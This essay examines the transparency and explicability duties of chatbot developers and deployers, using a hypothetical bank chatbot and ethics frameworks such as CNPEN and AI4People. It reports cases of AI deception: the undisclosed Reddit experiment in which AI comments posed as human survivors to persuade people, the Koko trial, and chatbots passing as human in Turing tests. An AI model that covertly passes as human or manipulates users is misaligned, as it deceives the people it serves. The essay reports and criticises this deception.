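# Transparency and Explicability of Chatbots: What Developers and Deployers Owe Their Users

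## Chatbots, the companies behind them and the origin of the two requirements

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is a machine that exchanges messages with people in ordinary language, in text or speech. Banks and insurers use chatbots to answer customers, phone makers build them into phones, and hospitals, schools and recruiters use them for advice, teaching and interviews. The word "chatbot" used to mean a program that worked only in writing and had no memory. The two names are now synonyms, and *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), an opinion by the French National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics (CNPEN), uses them interchangeably.

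That opinion also contains the two requirements discussed here. Transparency requires companies to give users the facts about a chatbot that are relevant to their choices. Explicability requires that people be able to find out how the chatbot works and who is responsible for it.

Joseph Weizenbaum built the first chatbot, ELIZA, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's words into questions. A sentence containing the word "computer", for example, could prompt the reply "Are you talking about me in particular?" Although the method was simple, people slipped into treating the exchange as a human conversation, a tendency still called the ELIZA effect. Most commercial chatbots of the following decades applied the same idea on a larger scale, matching the user's message to a rule that developers had written. Anyone who wanted to know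 why such a chatbot had given an answer could, at least in principle, find the rule that produced it, whereas the answers of present-day chatbots usually don't come from such a rule.

### How a chatbot produces a reply

A present-day chatbot is built around a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Its developer sets the function's billions of numbers by training, in which a computer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the numbers slightly after each wrong prediction. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI launched in 2020, had 175 billion such numbers and 570 gigabytes of training text, according to CNPEN. At this stage the model only continues text. Further training, on examples of good answers and on ratings of the model's own attempts, makes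 it answer questions, keep a certain tone and refuse some requests.

To produce a reply, the software runs the model, picks one of the likely next pieces of text, adds it to the end and repeats these steps until the reply is complete. The choice is normally partly random, so two people who ask the same question can get different wording and occasionally a different answer. CNPEN describes this as a reproducibility problem in which two outputs may be mathematically close but look different to the user, even with the same settings and input.

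For the user, though, the more important question is what text the model runs on. A model keeps no record of a conversation between one run and the next, so the software has to hand it everything it needs each time, as one long document. That document usually contains:

- the **system prompt**, a set of standing instructions from the developer or deployer, such as what name to use, what subjects to avoid and what to do with a complaint;
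- the **conversation so far**, both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies;
- sometimes **memory**, meaning notes that the software saved from earlier conversations with the same person;
- sometimes **search results**, which the software fetches after the model has output a query;
- sometimes the output of other **tools**, such as a calculator, a booking system or a customer database.

Many models also write intermediate steps before the reply, and companies differ in how much of this text they display. The user has therefore written only part of the text that the answer is based on, often a small part, and usually cannot see the rest.

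### One reply and three parties

An imaginary bank has a chatbot called Léa. A customer types that she has €5,000 she won't need for a year and asks where to put it. Léa recommends the bank's new one-year deposit, which pays 2.1% interest.

The developer is the company that trained the model. Its staff know roughly what text the model was trained on, which kinds of answer they rewarded, how it did on their tests and how often it states a wrong figure with full confidence. They know very little about this particular reply. If the bank rents access to the model, its instructions and the customer's question pass through the developer's computers, but normally nobody there reads them, and probably nobody there has heard of Léa. CNPEN says that developers in general are often unaware of the ethical tensions that come up in use, partly because nobody could have foreseen the consequences and partly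 because they did not look hard enough during design.

The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the chatbot under its own authority. It wrote the system prompt. Suppose it used the prompt to instruct the model to call itself Léa, discuss only the bank's own products, mention the new deposit wherever it fits and pass complaints to staff. The bank also connected the model to its table of interest rates and to the customer's account, decides how long to keep the transcript, and knows that it badly wants deposits this quarter. The developer does not see any of this unless somebody looks for it.

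But the bank also lacks some information about Léa. It received a finished model with some documentation and cannot inspect the training text. When the developer replaces one version of the model with the next, the bank may find out what changed only by watching how Léa behaves. If the bank bought Léa from a separate software firm that builds chatbots for banks, it may never have read the whole system prompt.

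The user sees a first name, a text box and a short recommendation. She may not know whether Léa is a person. She doesn't know that the instructions exclude every other bank, so she cannot tell whether the recommendation is the best place for her money or only the best among the products this bank sells. Every word of the reply may be true, and she could still be worse off for relying on it. Her general knowledge of the technology is unlikely to help. As CNPEN observes, users know little or nothing about what chatbots can do, and marketing often oversells their abilities.

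She also knows things that neither company does. Perhaps her job is insecure and she might need the €5,000 in March after all. A human adviser might have asked about this. If she had known that the chatbot's purpose was to sell deposits, she might have thought to mention it herself.

Sometimes one company is both developer and deployer. When somebody uses ChatGPT on OpenAI's own website, OpenAI has trained the model, written the system prompt and run the service. This removes the gap between developer and deployer but does not narrow the gap between the company and the user.

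Now suppose the bank's customer asks why she got this advice. Part of the answer lies in the bank's prompt and its rate table, and part in training that only the developer can describe. Even if both companies helped to explain the advice, their account might be incomplete, because in a machine-learning system the chain of causes behind an output is, in CNPEN's phrase, "opaque by construction". Telling users more therefore solves only part of the problem, since the bank could easily disclose some of the missing facts but no one involved knows the others.

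### Where the paired demand comes from

The word "explicability" came into AI ethics shortly before the French committee took it up. *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) compared six well-known statements of principle for AI, which contained 47 principles in total. Most fitted under the four headings already used in medical ethics: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. All six statements also called for people to be able to understand AI decisions and hold someone to account for them, under names such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility". These principles did not fit the four headings, so the paper merged them into a fifth, called explicability.

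Their reason for adding it applies well to Léa. Floridi and colleagues argue that the roles of doctor and patient are clear in medicine, but that with AI people could be either. The situation is also unequal from the start, they argue, because a small fraction of humanity designs technology that changes the daily lives of nearly everybody else. The other four principles also depend on the fifth. For example, a person cannot sensibly choose whether to hand a decision to a machine without some idea of how the machine would act in her place.

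The European Union's version followed within months. In June 2018 the European Commission set up an independent expert group on AI with 52 members and asked it for ethical guidance that companies could use. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, describes its work in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published a draft in December 2018, received comments from more than 500 people and organisations, and issued its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI on 8 April 2019. Explicability is one of the guidelines' four principles. The group derived seven more practical requirements from these principles, including transparency and, separately, accountability. The guidelines were voluntary, and Smuha reports that the group wanted concrete tools so that signing up would not become an empty public-relations exercise.

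The French opinion had a separate origin. In a letter of 15 July 2019, the Prime Minister asked the president of the country's national bioethics committee for a pilot inquiry into the ethics of digital technology. It was to focus particularly on AI in medical diagnosis, autonomous vehicles and conversational agents. CNPEN was set up that December to do the work. It had 27 members from universities, industry and public institutions, and its director was the computer scientist Claude Kirchner.

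The committee asked the public twenty groups of questions and received 96 contributions between July 2020 and January 2021. Respondents were sharply split on how human a chatbot should seem, and some wanted to stop chatbots from using the word "I". They widely agreed on transparency and respect for the user's autonomy. That agreement is weak evidence of what the public wants, since many of the respondents were lawyers and computer scientists and CNPEN itself says the answers are not representative. It is perhaps more telling that developers thought a chatbot would inevitably fail to give accurate information at times, whereas users blamed the mistakes on bad design.

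The members present adopted the text unanimously on 15 September 2021, as the committee's Opinion No. 3. At the end of the introduction, CNPEN writes that everyone involved "must observe transparency and explicability" so that values such as human autonomy, dignity and equity are respected. The two requirements are therefore means to an end, and CNPEN does not list them among the values themselves. It accepts that they can conflict with other aims, such as efficiency, and that people then have to weigh the conflict case by case. The quoted sentence has no footnote giving a source for the two requirements, but AI4People is a likely one. The roboticist Raja Chatila signed the AI4People article and later sat in the working group for the French opinion.

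"Everyone involved" means computer science researchers, to whom the committee primarily dedicated the opinion, as well as industry leaders and public authorities. The first of the opinion's two main parts discusses eight questions about the use of chatbots, including their status, the names people give them, manipulation, vulnerable users, work and "deadbots" that imitate the dead. The second discusses five questions about design. The opinion derives 13 recommendations, 10 design principles and 11 research questions from these discussions.

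It is less clear who has to carry them out. CNPEN's press release, *Agents conversationnels* (2021), assigns the design principles to industry and the 13 recommendations to public authorities. But six of the recommendations assign tasks to the manufacturer, and only four assign any to public authorities or the legislator. The recommendation on telling people that they are talking to a machine names nobody, which leaves an awkward gap when two or three companies are involved in the chatbot.

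The date explains part of this, since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year after the committee voted. In 2021 most chatbots on the market still followed strategies their developers had set in advance, and CNPEN describes the typical chatbot as a chain of modules for recognising speech, analysing meaning, choosing a dialogue strategy and so on. The committee does discuss GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, and calls the performance of such models a turning point. But it could not have described the present arrangement, in which thousands of organisations rent the same few models and steer each one with a page of instructions.

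CNPEN's list of responsible parties has become outdated for the same reason. It divides responsibility among the user, the developer, the "trainer" who selects the data and tunes the learning, and the "manufacturer" who releases the chatbot to the market. Léa's bank doesn't fit well into any of these roles. It offered Léa to the public, which seems to be the manufacturer's role, but it built almost none of the chatbot. The committee expected its work to become outdated in some such way and asked for the reflection to continue over the following three to five years, a period that ends in 2026.

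The questionnaire had already raised the practical question of what a company should tell people about its chatbot. The committee offered the purpose, the training text and the designer's name as examples. For the bank's customer, a fuller list of things she might want to hear would be:

1. that Léa is a machine, including a truthful answer if she asks;
2. what the chatbot is for;
3. whose instructions shape its replies, and what they leave out;
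4. what data it collects about her and what happens to them;
5. who gains if she takes the advice;
6. why she got this answer and not another;
7. who answers for the advice if it turns out to be wrong.

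## What transparency and explicability mean

The vocabulary in this field is inconsistent. CNPEN remarks that most companies and institutions accept the principles of explicability and interpretability, but that their meaning "seems to vary according to the source". The English edition of CNPEN's own opinion calls one section "explicability" in the table of contents and "explainability" on the page where it starts, probably because French normally uses one word, *explicabilité*, for both. The six statements of principle that Floridi and colleagues compared also use several names for roughly the same demand.

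Any set of definitions is therefore partly a choice. But the customer to whom Léa recommended the one-year deposit could ask six different questions about that reply, and answering one often does not answer the others.

| Notion | Her question | What the developer would have to provide | What the bank would have to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What should I know about Léa before I rely on it? | The model's known weaknesses, such as how often it gets figures wrong | The fact that Léa is a machine, recommends only the bank's products and has instructions to mention the new deposit |
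| Traceability | What went into this reply? | The version of the model that ran that day | The stored conversation, the system prompt and the rate table as they then stood |
| Reproducibility | Would Léa give me the same advice again? | Continued access to that version, with control over the random choice of words | The same stored text, to run through the model again |
| Interpretability | Can anyone follow how Léa gets from a question to an answer? | A model, or part of one, whose steps a person can follow | Any rules of its own that limit what Léa may recommend |
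| Explainability | Why this deposit, for me? | A method for finding out which parts of the text changed the answer | The reasons that concern her money, and the bank's commercial ones |
| Explicability | How does Léa work, and who answers for it? | An account of the model's training and tests, and of who is responsible for them | An explanation she can use, and a named office that answers for the advice |

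### Facts, records and repeat runs

Transparency means giving users the facts that bear on their choices, which takes more than publication. Suppose the developer publishes a 300-page technical file on training data and test results, and the bank links to it under the chat window. An auditor could use the file, but the customer can't. It also lacks the fact she most needs, that Léa recommends only the bank's own products, because the developer never looked at the bank's instructions. CNPEN would not accept the link as transparency, because the committee holds that the way a system functions must not be incomprehensible to its user and that information must reach the user in a clear and intelligible form.

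Some researchers use "transparency" much more narrowly. Edwards, Perrone and Doyle (2020), in *Transparency in Language Generation*, want people to know how much of a text a machine produced, and propose a scale from 0 to 5 modelled on the levels of driving automation. At level 0 a person writes and chooses every word. Level 1 includes chatbots that only present scripts written by people, and at levels 2 and 3 people and software share the work. At level 4 the software writes without supervision in one domain, and at level 5 it does so in any domain. No system had reached level 5 in 2020, though today's general-purpose chatbots fit the description. Léa, confined to one bank's products, would be at level 4. The customer would correctly learn from that label that no employee had written or checked the advice, but she still wouldn't know about the sales instruction.

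CNPEN thinks transparency in chatbots is mostly a matter of traceability, the ability to reconstruct what went into a reply. Under its design principle on the subject, a chatbot should be able to save parts of a conversation as evidence or for security, and auditors and courts should be able to access the chatbot's architecture, data and dialogue strategies. The committee admits that storing conversations conflicts with protecting personal data, and it leaves open how much to store.

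If the customer does need her €5,000 in March and complains, the bank can pull up the transcript, the prompt and the rates. An investigator will find both the instruction to mention the deposit and the customer's remark that she could spare the money for a year. Either could have produced the recommendation, and even a complete record of the inputs doesn't show which of them mattered.

Reproducibility means that the same text and settings give the same reply. The bank can easily lose it: it may hold every word of the conversation in March but be unable to run it again because the developer has withdrawn that version of the model. Reproducibility is also easy to achieve with useless replies. If the bank had Léa send one fixed sentence about the new deposit to everybody who mentions savings, the reply would be reproducible, but it would be wrong for many customers and wouldn't help anyone asking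 why. CNPEN lists the right amount of repetition in a chatbot's language as a question for research. Variation in wording presumably matters little to the customer as long as the recommendation stays the same.

### Following the steps and giving the reasons

People most often confuse interpretability with explainability. A system is interpretable if a suitably trained person can follow how it turns inputs into outputs, as with a table of five rules for choosing a savings product. Explainability concerns a particular output. Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, define it as the possibility of knowing how and why an algorithm gave the output it did, and treat it as a matter of degree. The distinction has legal consequences. The draft of the EU's AI Act required high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to "interpret" their output, but Grady (2022)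 complained in *The EU Should Clarify the Distinction Between Explainability and Interpretability* that it didn't specify what that meant.

One common way to explain an opaque system is to build a simpler algorithm that approximates it and take the reasons from the simpler one. This might appeal to a bank, since *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) lists finance among the areas where opacity is especially serious. But the paper also reports the criticism that such explanations are merely rationalisations after the fact.

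A system can also be transparent without being explicable. If the bank replaced Léa's model with a published formula containing forty weights, anybody could check each step, but most customers would understand no more than before. The comment *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability* warns of a related problem. Developers of opaque systems can buy or download attractive explanation tools, but few such tools exist for interpretable models, so the opaque system may seem easier to understand.

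The philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) distinguishes explaining how an action happened from explaining why. In *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, he imagines asking his daughter why she hit her brother. "I raised my right arm and moved it forward" would be true but beside the point, while "he took my favorite stuffed animal" is the kind of answer a parent wants. Similarly, the bank could tell its customer that the model gave every possible next word a probability and picked likely ones, but she wants to know what counted in favour of the deposit.

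Robbins also distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A chess player might choose a move because it makes the board look balanced, and it might also happen to be the best move. Similarly, the deposit Léa recommended could be the best in the country, but if Léa recommended it only because of the bank's sales drive, the customer would have no reason to trust Léa's next recommendation.

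### Three versions of explicability

Floridi and colleagues define explicability as combining intelligibility, which answers "how does it work?", and accountability, which answers "who is responsible for the way it works?" They recommend that people be able to get "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of socially important decisions, especially after something has gone wrong. They expect different industries to need different rules for such explanations.

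A company can provide either half alone. The bank could publish a complete and accurate account of Léa, including the system prompt, and state in its terms of use that it accepts no responsibility for anything Léa writes. Or it could promise to compensate customers for any loss caused by Léa's advice but refuse to explain that advice. Many customers would probably prefer the bank that pays. Floridi and colleagues argue that accountability requires some understanding of why a bad outcome arose. That isn't quite true of compensation, which a company can pay without knowing the cause. But if the bank doesn't know the cause, it can't stop the same thing from happening to the next customer, and it will have trouble dividing the cost of compensation with the developer.

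The EU expert group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which Socitm, a British association for people who run public-sector technology, describes as a checklist to guide developers and deployers. The group also made transparency and accountability separate requirements. This makes it easier to assign the wording of notices to one team and complaints to another, but also easier to do one job well and forget the other.

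The French version is more practical. CNPEN calls a chatbot explicable if technical solutions allow users to understand its replies by recognising a coherent "reasoning" behind them. The committee puts "reasoning" in quotation marks because it denies that the machine thinks. In its view, a chatbot has no common sense and does not understand the sentences it produces, so it may produce phrases like "lyrical milk" or answer "How are you?" with "It's a nice day". Such replies can upset people or end the conversation, and the committee holds developers responsible for these effects.

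Coherence was a reasonable requirement in 2021, but chatbots now meet it easily. If the customer asks Léa for its reasons, it will probably answer that she said she could spare the money for a year and that the one-year deposit pays more than an instant-access account. This answer is clear and relevant, and both statements may be correct. But it may be false as an explanation, because the prompt told Léa to mention the deposit wherever it fitted, and Léa would have done so whatever the customer had said about the year. She would recognise coherent reasoning that had nothing to do with the reply. The word "factual" in the AI4People recommendation is therefore important, and the French definition has no equivalent. Experiments are needed to find out how often models' explanations are faithful in this sense.

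### A means to other ends

A sceptic could accept all these definitions and still ask why transparency should count as a value, since it is good when it helps people choose well and can do harm when it doesn't. If the bank published every transcript so that anyone could check Léa's advice, it would expose its customers' finances. Publishing the part of the prompt that deals with suspected fraud would mostly help fraudsters. Cheon (2025) gives similar examples in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*. A full explanation of how software assessed job applicants might reveal sensitive information about them, and in an emergency the delay in producing an explanation may do more harm than the explanation does good.

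This does not refute Floridi and colleagues or CNPEN, who proposed the principle, because neither treats it as an end in itself. Some medical ethicists go further and argue that explicability is therefore not a principle at all. They reason that if doctors owe patients explanations for the sake of their safety and autonomy, the four traditional principles already cover the duty and a fifth adds nothing. *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* argues the opposite, using the example of a hospital that manages admissions with a model whose logic is inaccessible to the staff and patients involved. They lack a kind of knowledge, and there is also an ethical complaint.

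For a bank's customer, this dispute is largely about labels. Cheon's proposal is more useful. It treats explicability as a prima facie duty, which binds unless there is a good reason to override it. Cheon mainly has in mind systems that assess people, such as those that judge loan applications or parole, but extending the duty somewhat to cover Léa seems fair where somebody's savings are at stake. The bank would then have to justify each thing it withholds. It could easily justify withholding the fraud rules, but the only reason it could offer for withholding the deposit instruction is that customers who knew about it might take their money elsewhere.

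### Seeing without understanding

An engineer with full access to Léa's model could inspect everything in it and still understand very little. Buijsman (2026) explains in *Accuracy is not all you need!* that a neural network, the type of software behind language models, performs too many operations for anyone to survey, and that a single operation has no meaning a person could recognize. Engineers therefore know in general terms what the network does but not why it produced one output rather than another, which makes mistakes hard to foresee. Buijsman gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway.

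Understanding a chatbot doesn't guarantee control over it either. A customer who learns that Léa recommends only the bank's own products cannot rewrite Léa's prompt. She can check what other banks pay, which helps a good deal, but she has that option only because there are other banks. Someone whose benefits office uses a chatbot may have no other office to turn to.

I would be a mistake to conclude that disclosure is pointless.

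This objection is a strong reason not to publish a model's billions of parameters for bank customers, but it barely applies to a plain sentence about the bank's instructions, which anybody can understand and act on.

It also matters who receives the information. Robbins argues that an explanation should go to the person who uses the algorithm to decide, because others can't evaluate it. A heat map of a brain scan may help a physician but mean nothing to the patient. A loan applicant told that her debts were high relative to her income can't tell whether they were high enough to justify a refusal. Cheon thinks that the people who decide need explanations for the sake of their autonomy, and that the people affected need them so that their trust has some justification.

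The person who uses a chatbot is often also the person affected by its output. Cheon notes that people who follow a book recommendation on Amazon both use the algorithm and are affected by the result. Léa's customer is in the same position, but she has more at stake and lacks a bank officer's expertise. She needs someone to read the technical part for her, and Cheon allows for regulators who demand explicability on the public's behalf.

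### Does the requirement fall on the wrong thing?

Robbins makes the more basic objection that the need for an explanation comes from the harm an action can do, so it applies to the action or decision and not to the person or thing that made it. He demands an explanation when his daughter hits her brother but accepts a shrug when she suddenly starts to dance, and nobody would conclude from this that children in general must be "explicable".

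A general requirement of explicability would also rule out useful systems. Robbins cites software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and was 30 seconds faster on average, but it gives no reasons. Robbins thinks it can't do harm, because operators without it would have missed the same cases. However, Robbins concedes in a footnote that operators might come to rely on it and stop noticing heart attacks for themselves.

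The catch in Robbins's title is that an explanation is useful for checking a decision only when machine learning is unnecessary. Somebody must already know which considerations are acceptable, and in that case, he argues, programmers can write them down as ordinary rules. He concludes that decisions that need explaining should go to people or to hand-written rules, and that opaque systems should do the rest.

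This is rather good engineering advice for the bank. The bank knows what should count when somebody has €5,000 to put away: how long she can spare it, whether she might need it early, what she owes and what each product pays. It could write rules to choose the product, and use the language model only to understand the question and phrase the answer. A clerk could then look up the reason for every recommendation.

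However, this change would not remove the sales instruction. Robbins observes that hand-written rules are opaque only when an institution hides them, and calls that problem very important but leaves it to others. It is the main problem in Léa's case, because the most important thing the customer doesn't know is the sales instruction, a sentence in ordinary language that the bank could show her tomorrow.

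The objection fits chatbots less well than loan software. In one afternoon Léa may give out opening hours, reword a letter, recommend a deposit and help a widow close her husband's account. The need for an explanation changes from one message to the next, so the bank has to build the means to provide one before it is needed. This makes a case for placing a requirement on the system after all.

The bank also can't defend itself by saying that the customer makes the final decision. Robbins uses that argument for software that flags suspicious card payments, where the customer confirms or denies the purchase. Cardholders can do this because they know what they bought, but Léa's customer asked about the deposit because she didn't know whether it was a good one.

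The catch also seems too strong. People can reject a bad reason without having a full list of good ones. One well-known model for pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowered the risk of death, because the hospitals in its data had given asthmatic patients especially intensive care. A doctor who saw this would know not to send asthmatics home, even without a complete formula for predicting who will die. Robbins accepts that explanations can reveal new considerations but thinks that programmers could then add them to the rules. That works where a short list captures most of what the model does. Several decades of rule-based chatbots suggest that it doesn't work for conversation.

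### Replies from medicine

Most of the published replies come from medical ethics, where the debate has merged with one about whether accuracy matters more than explainability in medical AI. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that it does. He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing how they worked, and argued that requiring explanations could make systems less accurate and so harm patients.

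Rueda and colleagues answer with the example of allocating livers for transplant. They agree that accurate predictions help doctors do the most good with scarce organs. But they argue that the procedure must also be fair to patients who don't get a liver, and that nobody can properly check an algorithm for bias or hold anyone to account if it can't be explained. They also doubt that making a system explainable always makes it less accurate, since some medical systems are both explainable and accurate. Buijsman likewise reports that studies have found no clear trade-off.

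This is a good answer to London but a weaker one to Robbins, who would presumably say that liver allocation decisions need explaining and that opaque systems shouldn't make them. It also applies only partly to Léa's case. Deposits aren't scarce, so no customer loses one to another. But the bank profits from its own advice, which is a reason for suspicion that doesn't exist in the transplant case.

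Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, disputes Robbins's conclusion that the reason for making AI explicable is the knowledge we gain and not a moral obligation. Herzog argues that explicability has ethical benefits as well as epistemic ones, and finds an ethical benefit in the direct contact between patient and physician. *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* grants that human thinking is opaque too, but points out that colleagues can ask a doctor to justify a conclusion. As a compromise, it recommends auditing the outputs in other ways where full explicability is impossible. The bank could do this by having independent advisers review a thousand of Léa's recommendations. They would learn how often the advice was bad without being able to explain any single reply.

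Buijsman challenges London's side by its own standard, results. An accurate system improves decisions only if people use it well, and often they don't. In one experiment, participants tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews with help from an AI system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with it, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases, and they scored 53.9%, against 55.5% for people without help. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

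These results show that accuracy isn't enough, but not that explanations would have helped. As Buijsman describes the experiments, neither compared explained advice with unexplained advice. Buijsman also admits that today's explanations usually fall short of what their defenders want from them.

Buijsman concludes, much as Robbins does, that the final decision has to be explainable, and that an opaque system may assist with it as long as a person can explain the decision without referring to the system. He would therefore avoid arrangements in which people merely check a machine's outputs.

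No employee makes the decision at Léa's bank, so the customer has to be able to explain it. Suppose the customer's sister asks why she tied up €5,000 for a year. She can answer if the chatbot gave her the interest rate, the cost of withdrawing early and a warning that other banks might pay more, but not if it only gave her a recommendation. With that information, she can explain her decision without mentioning Léa, even though nobody can explain the model.

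## The argument from the user's autonomy

If the customer can give her sister good reasons for choosing the deposit, the decision was probably her own. It would be less her own if she had followed the advice only because she took Léa for an employee who had compared every bank in the country. Autonomy is a person's capacity to form beliefs and make choices by her own lights, without anyone deceiving or covertly steering her. The argument that companies must respect it by telling users about their chatbots has four premises:

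1. A choice is not fully autonomous if it rests on a material false belief that another party induced or knowingly left in place.
2. Whether the speaker is a machine, and whom it serves, is material to what people reveal, believe, buy and feel.
3. Users often cannot find this out for themselves.
4. Developers and deployers can tell them at modest cost.

The conclusion is that developers and deployers ought to tell them. None of the four stated premises contains an "ought", so the argument needs an unstated premise that a company shouldn't leave its users' autonomy impaired when it could easily avoid doing so. Few people would deny that premise, and the disputes are about the other four.

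### Deception and hidden influence

Deceiving people means causing them to believe something false, and a company can do this without making a false statement. The bank put a woman's first name, Léa, on a chat window where customers might expect an employee. Some of them will conclude that Léa is a woman who works there, although the bank never wrote this.

Premise 1 also covers false beliefs that a company merely leaves uncorrected. This is more demanding than a ban on lying, since people usually blame silence less, but French contract law already imposes such a duty. Under articles of the Civil Code that CNPEN cites, a party who knows a fact that is decisive for the other's consent must disclose it if the other doesn't know it, and deliberately concealing such a fact counts as fraud. The premise applies the same idea outside contracts, to what people confide, believe and feel.

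A false belief is material if learning the truth would give the person a reason to reconsider her choice, even if she ends up making the same one. If the customer wrongly believes that Léa compared other banks, the truth gives her such a reason, even if this deposit turns out to be the best one available. Learning that she was wrong to think the bank's computers are in Lyon does not. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) makes the stronger claim that deception and a lack of transparency "always circumvent" rational decision-making. That can't be right about transparency in general, because the bank doesn't circumvent the customer's rational decision-making by not telling her where its computers are.

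Manipulation is a broader notion than deception. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* that online manipulation can cost people money but that the deeper harm is to their autonomy. They define manipulation as hidden influence. A persuader offers reasons that the other person can examine. Someone who coerces removes every acceptable alternative, but the victim sees what is happening. A manipulator shapes the decision without the person noticing, often by exploiting a weakness, and can do so using only true statements.

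Nobody is aware of everything that influences them, so the account has to explain which influences count as hidden. Its defenders answer that people rely on assumptions that are usually right. A smoker who sees a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet can guess who put it there and why, without knowing how it works psychologically. If smokers learned that the alcohol industry had bribed officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would drink instead, they would rightly feel manipulated.

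By this test, Léa's case is closer than it first seems. Most people would expect a bank's chatbot to sell the bank's products, as they would a clerk. Fewer would guess that the bank had told the model to mention one particular deposit wherever it fits. The bank could reply that customers know roughly what banks are like, and this would be true of some customers.

Other philosophers deny that manipulation has to be hidden, since people can guilt-trip someone openly. One of them defines manipulation as careless influence, in which the manipulator wants an effect and doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see good reasons. If that is correct, the bank could publish its sales instruction and still manipulate its customers. This wouldn't refute premise 1, but disclosure would protect autonomy less than the argument implies.

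### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. Users post an opinion for others to argue against and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. The forum bans AI-generated comments, and the team did not disclose that it was posting them. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported more than 1,700 comments, including some in which the accounts posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter and a worker at a domestic violence shelter.

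According to the team's write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the software assigned each post at random to one of three methods. In the first, the models received only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political leanings, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model the team had trained on comments that had earned deltas. The software produced 16 candidate replies, a model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked that reply for harmful content.

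After discarding posts that people later deleted, the team had 478 left. The models' comments earned a delta 17% of the time with the first method, 18% with the second and 9% with the third, against 3% for ordinary members' comments. The comparison somewhat favors the models, because each of their comments was the best of sixteen drafts, and most members don't write that many. Guessing people's personal details made almost no difference, although it sounds like the most manipulative part of the design.

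The team had no group of readers who knew that a model had written the comments, so the results can't show how much the false belief contributed. The team's excuse for not disclosing this is better evidence for premise 2. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the researchers told the forum's moderators that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". This makes sense only if the team expected members to treat the comments differently or moderators to remove them. Either way, it expected the fact to matter to the people who weren't told.

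One experiment seems to support the opposite view. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports on 955 participants who each named a conspiracy theory or some other belief that most experts would reject. OpenAI's GPT-4o then used facts to argue against the belief over two rounds of conversation. Participants' belief fell whether or not they recognised that they were talking to an AI.

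This is a problem for anyone who thinks that people always believe a machine less. It is less of a problem for premise 2, because participants could weigh or look up a fact whoever stated it. A reader cannot do that with a story about working in a shelter. The only reason to believe such a story is that the speaker was there, and in this case there was no speaker who had been anywhere. Whether the speaker is a machine therefore matters most when the message is testimony, and somewhat less when it is an argument. (Experiments on labelled chatbots give a mixed picture of how much people's behaviour changes.)

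The experiment also affected people who never read any of the comments. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at a Cornell University laboratory that studies online communities, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. Members now have a reason to doubt honest comments too, and an argument about one user's autonomy doesn't account for that harm.

### The Koko trial

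Koko is a service where people ask for emotional support and other users answer. In October 2022 it let the people answering draft their messages with a bot built on GPT-3. They could edit a draft, send it unchanged or reject it. About 4,000 users sent 30,000 messages with the bot's help. In January 2023 the co-founder Rob Morris wrote on Twitter that recipients had rated these messages significantly higher than ones written by humans alone and that response times had halved. But he also wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine ...".

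Read literally, this illustrates premises 1 and 2 almost perfectly. Morris soon said that people had misread it. In Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, he explains that the "people" were himself and his team, who found the messages sterile. He says users had heard about the bot when they signed up, and that every message it helped write carried a note that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the medical ethicist Arthur Caplan found it "somewhat murky" whether users had known or consented, and said the trial was highly unethical if they hadn't.

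Even if Morris's version is correct, the note didn't tell recipients how much a person had contributed. It would have read the same whether a volunteer had spent ten minutes rewriting the draft or had clicked "send" without reading it. To a lonely person, that difference could matter more than the wording. Good advice is useful whoever writes it, but part of the comfort of a kind message is that another person took the trouble to write it. The high ratings are evidence that the messages were well written, and perhaps that they helped, but they don't establish what recipients thought they were getting.

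Koko is therefore better used as evidence that an accurate label can leave the important false belief uncorrected. Commentators often cite it to show that undisclosed AI harms people, but it is poor evidence for that claim.

### Can users tell for themselves?

Premise 3 would fail if people could easily recognise a chatbot. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 students and online workers play a version of the game that Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Each participant exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. Someone guessing at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

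| Machine | Instructions it received | Games in which participants took it for the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Play a shy young person who uses slang and knows internet culture | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | The same | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Only to convince the participant that it is human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Only to convince the participant that it is human | 36% |
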